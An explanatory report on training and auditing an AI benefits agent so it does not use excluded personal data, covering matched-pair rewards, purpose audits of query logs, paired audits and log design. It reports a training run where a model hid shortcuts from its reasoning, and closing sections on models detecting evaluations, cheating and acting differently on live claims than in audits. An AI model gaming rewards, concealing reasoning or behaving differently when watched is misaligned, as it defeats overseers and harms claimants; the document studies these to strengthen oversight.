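|---|---|
| One permit is valid and the other has lapsed | Same decision, reason and risk score |
| Only one has prenatal appointments | Same decision, reason and risk score |
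| One's pay falls to the maternity rate, the other's falls by a similar amount after a cut in hours | Same, if both incomes are below the limit |
| One income is €1,000 below the limit, the other €1,000 above | Approve one, refuse the other |

The pair with reduced pay covers the gap in the mathematical definition because it discourages the agent from using a conclusion drawn from permitted payments.

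A language model can give different answers to the same claim, so the developer should run each claim several times. For pairs of claims that should get the same result, the reward could be the share of correct decisions minus the difference between the two refusal rates. Suppose both claimants qualify and the agent decides each claim 20 times. It wrongly refuses the claimant with a valid permit once and the one with a lapsed permit seven times. It is right in 32 of 40 runs, or 80%, and the refusal rates differ by 30 percentage points, so the reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An agent that wrongly refused each claimant four times would also be right in 80% of runs, but it would earn 0.8 because its refusal rates would be equal.

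Training on invented records avoids the need for a legal basis to use real people's files, but the records have to be plausible. When a permit lapses, a benefit often stops too, which changes the claimant's income. A developer who edits only the expiry date will produce unrealistic records. The training set should also include cases covered by the agreed exceptions, such as a child with three fractures, or the agent would learn to ignore them.

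The developer should keep some kinds of excluded data for testing only. For example, German tax records can show church tax, which reveals religion. If an agent trained on cases about permits and pregnancies also ignores church tax, it has probably learned something general about its mandate. An agency can use new pairs of this kind to audit the finished agent.

### When training reaches the model's reasoning

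Google's experience is a warning to developers who might also want to penalise the agent for writing "probably pregnant" in its reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

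Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

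If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

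We might expect the same from forbidden inferences by analogy, because in both cases the developer can see what the model writes but not everything that affects its answer. A penalty on the writing may remove the evidence without stopping the behaviour. But in Google's run, the model had an incentive to keep taking shortcuts because they raised its score. Inferring a pregnancy would not raise the subsidy agent's reward if that reward depends only on the scheme's rules.

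The analogy is much stronger if the developer uses officials' past decisions as the correct answers. If officials refused more claims from people with lapsed permits, an agent that uses the permit will predict those decisions better and earn more reward, and a penalty on mentioning permits will teach it to hide the reason. The developer can remove most of that incentive by labelling claims according to the scheme's rules and rewarding equal treatment of matched claimants.

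Lan et al. score only the final answer, which leaves the model free to discuss restricted details in its reasoning. The two-teacher method adjusts every token the model writes, including its reasoning. A developer who used it on a reasoning model should therefore check whether the model uses the excluded data less or only mentions it less.

Leaving the agent's reasoning untrained weakens privacy, because the reasoning may contain an inference that the agent should not record. Cheng and colleagues object to methods that elicit explicit privacy reasoning for this reason. The agency could keep the reasoning out of the case file and the agent's memory, let only an auditor read it, and delete it after a short period. This would be better than training the agent to produce reasoning that looks clean but no longer explains its decisions.

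### From personal assistants to public records

Nearly all of this research concerns assistants that handle their own user's data. There is some evidence that what they learn transfers to new tasks of the same kind. After training on Lan et al.'s invented tasks, Qwen2.5-7B did better on PrivacyLens, which has longer contexts and more tool use. The share of its helpful responses that leaked information fell from 52.4% to 33.9%, and its average helpfulness rose slightly. Tamber and colleagues also report gains on PrivacyLens and CIMemories, neither of which they used in training.

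Transfer from PrivacyLens to ConfAIde was less consistent. Cheng and colleagues say their trained models outperformed the originals, but their detailed results are mixed. On a secret-keeping task, Mistral-7B's failure rate fell from 95% to between 80% and 84%, while Qwen-4B's rose slightly from 72%.

These tests resemble each other more than they resemble work in a benefits office. A personal assistant mostly protects its user's information from other people, but the subsidy agent has to protect a claimant's information from the agency that instructs it, so it would be a fault if the agent habitually shared freely with the person in charge. The assistant tasks also include the restricted details in the text, so the model only has to leave them out. The subsidy agent may infer a sensitive detail, such as "probably pregnant", that appears nowhere in the claimant's records.

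The standard of correct behaviour also changes. The people who judged responses for Tamber and colleagues used their own sense of what is appropriate, whereas the limits on a subsidy agent come from statutes and agreements between agencies. This makes some examples easier to label, since a matching agreement lists its permitted fields. But ordinary intuition could mislead the agent, because many people would think it reasonable to tell an official about a lapsed permit even when the rules don't allow it.

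Teaching a model the relevant law would not be enough. Cheng and colleagues distinguish understanding regulations from acting on them, and PrivacyLens found that models could recognise a privacy norm and still break it during a task. Fei and Yang's fine-tuning experiment is closer to the subsidy agent's work because it used databases, but it covered permission to read columns, not the conclusions drawn from the data in them.

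No published experiment seems to have trained a model on assistant tasks and then tested it on linked public records. A developer could run a small experiment of this kind with the matched claimants above. Without training the model on any claims, they would measure whether assistant training narrowed the gap between its refusal rates for valid and lapsed permits.

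## How can anyone check that an agent kept to its purpose?

Training may narrow the gap in how an agent treats claimants with valid and lapsed permits, but the agency still has to check whether any gap remains. An auditor can examine the agent's queries to see whether each one served the claim, but has to compare decisions to find out whether excluded data changed any of them.

### When a query is for a purpose

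Privacy laws allow officials to use data only "for" certain purposes, but seldom define "for". Early software for enforcing such rules relied on someone having already labelled each action with its purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is "for" a purpose when it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

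One example is a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that the physician also owns. US medical-privacy law permits the transfer for treatment, but an auditor might suspect that the motive was profit. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong, the physician could have reached a diagnosis without the transfer, so the transfer was not for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was part of a plan for reaching a diagnosis and therefore was for treatment, even if an MRI would have worked equally well or the practice's test then failed.

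Tschantz and colleagues express this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and a reward for how well each action serves the purpose. Later rewards count for less. An action is for the purpose only if it belongs to a strategy that has the highest expected total reward and no unnecessary steps.

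In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12 points. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, a physician who makes the diagnosis straight after a clear X-ray earns 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 points, while one who sends the image away first earns 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment would not choose the lower score, so the auditor can conclude that the transfer had another purpose.

The definition also fits ordinary usage. In a survey, people's judgements about purpose matched it much more closely than an older definition based only on whether an action furthered the purpose.

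### Auditing a query log

An auditor could apply the same test to the subsidy agent's log for claim 4417.

| Query | Could the agent have decided the claim equally well without it? |
|---|---|
| Monthly income in the tax records | No |
| Number of dependants on the insurance policy | No |
| Insurance appointments since March | Yes |
| Current address in the vehicle records | No |

The auditor works out every plan an agent might have followed if it were only trying to decide the claim, and compares these plans with the log. If the log shows that the agent read the appointments and none of the plans includes that step, the agent broke the rule that it may use the records only to decide claims.

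Now suppose the claimant has declared a newborn who is not yet on the policy. A birth record would settle the size of the household, so the same query could be part of deciding the claim. But an agent collecting health data for another purpose would send it too, and the auditor could not tell which had happened. The physician's case is ambiguous in the same way, because sending an unclear X-ray is the best strategy for both treatment and profit. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that allows only certain purposes. The auditor can show at most that the agent behaved as a compliant one would have.

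If a rule forbids one particular purpose, an auditor can prove that an agent complied but not that it broke the rule. For example, if the agent must not look for lapsed permits, the auditor can clear it when no plan for finding them would have produced the log of its actions. Other logs are inconclusive, and Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only those that fit the forbidden purpose but no permitted one.

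Their definition assumes that the agent plans well, which is questionable for a language model. An agent may open the wrong table by mistake, or fetch a whole row because the query is easier to write. The audit would treat this as outside the purpose even though the agent had no other purpose. A benefits office can accept that result, since data minimisation forbids unnecessary reading whatever the reason, but it should not treat every wasteful query as evidence of snooping.

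Other researchers compare the log with a fixed procedure, so the auditor does not have to reconstruct a plan. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt treat a purpose as a business process and use formal models of how processes exchange data to audit compliance with the GDPR. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) starts from the planning definition but represents the plan as a workflow. Its framework checks both that a user may take an action for the stated purpose and that the purpose can still be achieved. Either approach would suit routine claims. In a disputed claim, the agent chooses its own steps, and the agency is unlikely to be able to list them all beforehand.

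All these methods check the steps an agent takes, but an agent can take a proper step and then misuse the result. For example, the agent might open the insurance record to confirm the birth, notice that the claimant is being treated for depression, and hold the claim for extra checks because of it. Every query is part of a plan for deciding the claim, but using the health information this way breaches the purpose limit.

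### Why one run is not enough

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give a condition that covers this kind of breach. For any two runs of the agent, r1 and r2:

```
if    task(r1)      = task(r2)
and   permitted(r1) = permitted(r2)
then  output(r1)    = output(r2)
```

Here "task" is the request and its declared purpose, "permitted" is the information that the purpose allows the agent to use, and "output" is the part of the result that the policy covers. If two cases have the same task and the same permitted information, the agent must produce the same output for both. If the outputs differ, they depend on something the purpose excludes.

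Consider two claimants who differ only in their health records.

| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide the claim | Decide the claim |
| Income | €1,900 a month | €1,900 a month |
| Household | Three people | Three people |
| Address | Matches the claim | Matches the claim |
| Health records | No recent treatment | Treatment for depression |
| Output | Approve | Hold: "household size needs confirming" |

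This pair has the same task and permitted data but different outputs, so it breaches the condition. Neither output looks wrong on its own. An agent that held every three-person household for extra checks would have sent claimant B the same reply without using any health data, so an auditor who has only B's file cannot tell whether the agent used health data.

Pandey and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every monitor that looks at one run at a time. The condition compares runs, and a single run compared with itself always satisfies it. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run and miss all of these breaches, however sophisticated the monitor or detailed the log.

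According to Pandey and colleagues, an agency that wants to detect such breaches must tolerate false alarms, test the agent offline on matched cases, or compare runs while the agent is working. An agency that uses information-flow control, in which labels follow data through a computation, has to tolerate false alarms. To catch this kind of influence, information-flow control would have to block almost everything the agent produced after reading a health record, including proper decisions.

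Monitoring single runs is still useful for catching open breaches, and some false alarms are worth accepting to do so. If the agent writes "depression, so hold the claim" in its working notes, a supervisor should act on that, even though the note might not have affected the result. But if a monitor has been tuned to avoid all false alarms, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that health records didn't influence decisions.

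### What the tests found

Pandey and colleagues tested the idea on a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but must not let its offers depend on why the user is busy. In two runs with the same free slots, the assistant offered slot 10 when a busy slot was an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it was a confidential interview.

Nine language models then acted as judges. Each reviewed 30 cases (ten versions of the scenario, three times each) and could block any action it judged improper.

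| What the judge saw | Cases blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A run from the mismatched pair, one action at a time | None for eight judges; 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless run, one action at a time | None for seven judges; 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An open breach, in which the assistant forwards data to an outsider | 30 for all nine judges |
| Both runs of the mismatched pair together | 30 for eight judges; 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

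All the judges blocked the open breach every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6 blocked three cases from the mismatched pair, but it also blocked a harmless one, so it was probably just a little more likely to block in general. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that a judge given both runs can still miss the difference between them.

The results do not include harmless pairs shown together, so they do not show how many false alarms these judges would raise in a paired audit. A judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30. For structured outputs, an agency could instead use an ordinary program to check whether two outputs have the same decision, reasons and risk score.

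Pandey and colleagues also looked for the breach in a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They held the free slots fixed, varied only the hidden reason, and found no leaks in 80 trials. The true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7%, the upper bound at 95% confidence, because a rate that high would produce no leaks in 80 trials about 5% of the time. A benefits office should want a much lower bound, because 3.7% of a million claims is 37,000. It would need about 3,000 trials without a leak to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

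Their first analysis had indicated a leak, and they got the same result when they repeated the test. But the raw outputs showed that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. The program that measured the outputs had been counting a word that happened to appear when the phrasing differed.

An auditor of the subsidy agent could make the same mistake by comparing the wording of letters. But an auditor who compared only "approve" and "refuse" would miss an agent that approves everyone and makes people with health problems wait longer. The office has to decide beforehand what counts as a difference. It could sensibly include the decision, the stated reason, the risk score, any extra checks and the waiting time.

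### Running a paired audit

In a paired audit, the auditor runs the agent on two cases that differ only in data the agent's purpose doesn't allow it to use, and checks whether the output changes. A single difference may be due to chance, so the auditor has to run each case many times and compare how often each result occurs.

Suppose the agent holds 5% of claims for extra checks when the health record is empty. The table shows how many runs the auditor needs with each kind of record to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

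| Share held when the record shows depression | Runs needed with each kind of record |
|---|---|
| 15% | About 140 |
| 10% | About 435 |
| 6% | About 8,160 |

The runs should cover many different claims, since an agent might use health records only when incomes are close to the limit. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can prove that the influence is zero, because an agent with a small enough leak can look the same as an agent with none.

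An auditor can give an agent the same case as often as necessary, changing one detail and clearing its memory between runs. No office could audit its human staff this way, because a caseworker would notice the repeated file and would not decide 8,160 files for the sake of a test. An agent's unstated prejudice is hard to detect from its records, but it is easier to test for than a person's.

The condition, like the equation in *It Takes Two*, does not cover conclusions the agent draws from permitted data. The auditor therefore also needs the pair from the training set in which one claimant's pay falls to the maternity rate and the other's falls after a cut in hours.

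### Deciding from permitted data alone

The agency could also prevent the breach instead of looking for it afterwards. If the agent produces each decision from the permitted data alone, excluded records cannot affect the decision. Pandey and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, a technique that runs a program once for each level of secrecy and gives each run only the data for its level.

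The subsidy agent could work in the same way. One run would receive the claimant's income, household size and address and decide the claim. If a statute also told the agency to watch for injured children, a separate run could read the treatment records, and the system would let it write only to the child-protection officer, not to the caseworker or claimant. Auditing would be much simpler, because the auditor could check which data went into the deciding run instead of comparing thousands of outputs.

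This requires an extra run for each claim that needs one, and the deciding run loses any help that the excluded data would have given. Excluding health data makes no difference to a routine claim, because the scheme's rules do not use it. In a case like the undeclared newborn, a hospital record could settle the matter in seconds, but the deciding run is not allowed to see it, so the office has to write to the claimant for a birth certificate and wait for the reply.

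An agency might recover the lost help by letting a run with wider access choose which records to pass on. But the excluded data can then influence that choice, as with the language-model filter in front of an agent. A fixed program that releases only "birth confirmed" would be safer. For routine claims, deciding from permitted data alone is clearly the better default. Paired audits are more useful for disputed claims, where the agency has to give the agent more data than it turns out to need.

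### What the log has to hold

Both kinds of audit depend on good records. A log entry for one query might look like this:

```
claim:      4417 (open)
purpose:    checking household size
authority:  matching agreement, dependants field
query:      count dependants on the claimant's policy
rows read:  policy record, version of 3 March
output:     "2 dependants", sent to the deciding run
agent:      model version, instructions, time
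```

An auditor needs a log of the agent's purpose and queries to judge whether each query was part of a plan for deciding the claim. The log should also include the rows returned, because the agent may have received much more than it asked about, and any queries that returned no rows. The auditor can use the agent's output to compare the claim with others. To run the same claim again, the auditor also needs the model version, the instructions and the records as they stood on the day of the original run.

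The system between the agent and the database should log each query and the rows returned, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out, by mistake or deliberately. The purpose is harder to verify because it usually comes from the agent or the official, so the auditor should treat it as a claim to test.

A complete log also creates a new privacy risk, because it shows in one place which people applied for help and which of their records the agency consulted. The agency can reduce the risk by storing references to rows instead of their contents, setting a deletion date and keeping the log away from caseworkers. If the log stores only references, the source agencies would have to keep old versions of their records for as long as an auditor might need them.

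A running log can catch some breaches that no single action reveals. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on its total disclosures. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was within the rules. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still allowed 20 breaches. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of the harmless runs. This guard does not need to compare runs, because the total builds up within one run. An agency could limit how many facts an agent collects about one claimant in the same way.

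Official guidance on agents is less specific. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI, which supplements its technical standard for AI, requires agencies to establish secure and reliable data exchange between agents, and suggests audit logs and access controls as ways to do this. Its statements on data do not mention purpose limits. An agency could follow them by logging what each agent sent and to which agent, without recording the reason, so an auditor could not tell from the log why the data was sent.

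### Showing people who used their records

The people in the records can check some things that an auditor cannot. They know, for example, whether they applied for a subsidy. The US Privacy Act gives them a limited way to check how their records were shared. When a federal agency discloses someone's record to another body, it generally has to note the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address. It must keep this accounting for at least five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer. People can ask to see the entries about themselves, except for disclosures made at a law-enforcement agency's written request.

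The accounting does not cover disclosures to the agency's own staff who need a record for their work. If a federal health insurer sent the energy agency a claimant's record, the insurer would have to log the disclosure once. The energy agency's agent could then query its copy forty times, and none of those queries would appear in the accounting. As one agency holds more data, the accounting covers less of how that data is used. A federated system has an advantage over a warehouse in this respect, because each query to another agency can count as a disclosure.

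Estonia's online data tracker lets residents see directly which public bodies have looked up their data in participating databases. In the subsidy case, a similar service could expose an official who opened a false claim in a neighbour's name, because the neighbour would know they had never applied.

An agent that ran dozens of queries on each claim would make such a list very long. The service could group them, for example as "energy agency, checking household size, four records", and let people open the details. It would have to delay some entries, since a parent suspected of hurting a child should not learn of an inquiry from a website. The list would also show only that the agent had read the insurance record, not how it used the information. If the agent held a claimant for extra checks because of depression, that person's entry would look the same as everyone else's.

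### Checking outputs before release

Research centres that hold confidential statistics let approved researchers analyse detailed records in a secure setting. Staff inspect the results before the researchers may take them away. They look for small counts, totals that one person or firm dominates, and tables that would expose someone if a reader subtracted one from another. Some centres have a second person repeat the inspection.

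An energy agency could adopt this check for the agent's forecasts and regional totals. The agent would send a table of expected claims by postcode to a checker, who would merge any postcode with only three recipients into a larger area before anyone else saw the table. The check works on a finished table, however the agent produced it, but the checker does need to know about earlier releases, including those from other agencies.

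Decisions on individual claims are less suited to having a person check each one. Spending two minutes on each of a million decisions would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 20 people's working years, and would cancel much of the agent's benefit. The checker would also see one output at a time and would have the same blind spot as the nine judges. The letter telling claimant B that "household size needs confirming" contains no health data and discloses nothing about anyone else, so a checker would release it. The agency would do better to have people check a random sample of letters for open breaches and spend the rest of the effort on paired audits.

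### An agent that suspects a test

A paired audit is informative only if the agent treats audit cases like real claims. That is becoming harder to assume, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

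A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore separates awareness from invariance, which is how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Invariance is a goal in Claude's constitution, but the Anthropic figures that cheema quotes suggest that awareness often affects behaviour. A reviewer with access to the models' internal workings connected suspicion of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. These figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse.

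Experiments that tell a model about the test have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the environment measured agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This is only early evidence, because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment designed to tempt the model.

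*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found a gap in the other direction, with all six models tested doing worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially changed its success rate, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

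Their result suggests that an auditor should worry most about an agent guessing what the audit measures. Two files identical except for a diagnosis of depression make a fairly obvious test if the agent sees both. The auditor should therefore present them in separate runs, without shared memory, through the same system that delivers real claims.

Comparing pairs does not cancel out the effect of suspicion. If the agent ignores health records whenever it suspects an audit, both halves of each pair will get the same result and the audit will find nothing. To guard against this, the auditor can start from decisions the agent has already made on real claims. Suppose the auditor takes 10,000 closed claims from people with a record of depression and runs each again twice, once unchanged and once with an ordinary health record in place of the real one. The results might be:

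| Run | Health record | Claims held for extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Real | 9% |
| First rerun | Real | 5% |
| Second rerun | Ordinary | 5% |

The agent behaved differently when the claims were live. The original decisions and the first rerun used the same records, instructions and model, yet there is a gap of four percentage points between them on 10,000 claims, which is far too large to be chance. An ordinary paired audit would still clear the agent, because the two reruns agree. The gap does not prove that the agent used the health records, but the office can no longer rely on the agreement between the reruns, and it should have people review the claims that the agent held only the first time.
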